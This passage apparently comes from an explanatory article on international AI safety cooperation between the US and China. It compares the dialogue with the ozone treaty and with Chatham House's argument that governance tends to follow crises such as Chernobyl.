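Each country gives up little by sharing testing methods and warnings, and still benefits if the other does nothing in return. A limit on training would be much harder to agree on, because the country that broke it could gain a military or commercial lead. The dialogue has no trade restrictions like the Montreal Protocol's to discourage violations. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its controls on China's access to advanced chips, but it did so to stay ahead of China and did not offer to relax them in return for safety measures.

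Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. It cites the Chernobyl disaster, which led to international nuclear safety rules, and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to stricter banking regulation. In both cases, experts had long understood the risks.

The ozone treaty is a partial exception. Governments agreed to cut CFCs after scientists found the Antarctic ozone hole but before most of the predicted skin cancers could occur. An alarming measurement helped persuade them to act, as a disaster might have. AI has no comparable measurement that both governments accept, though sharing test methods might help them develop one.

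Chatham House warns that a crisis may produce bad rules as well as good ones, and that the outcome depends heavily on technical and institutional preparation. Governments that already had a working channel for reporting incidents and an agreed way to test models could build on both when writing new rules. They would also be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.
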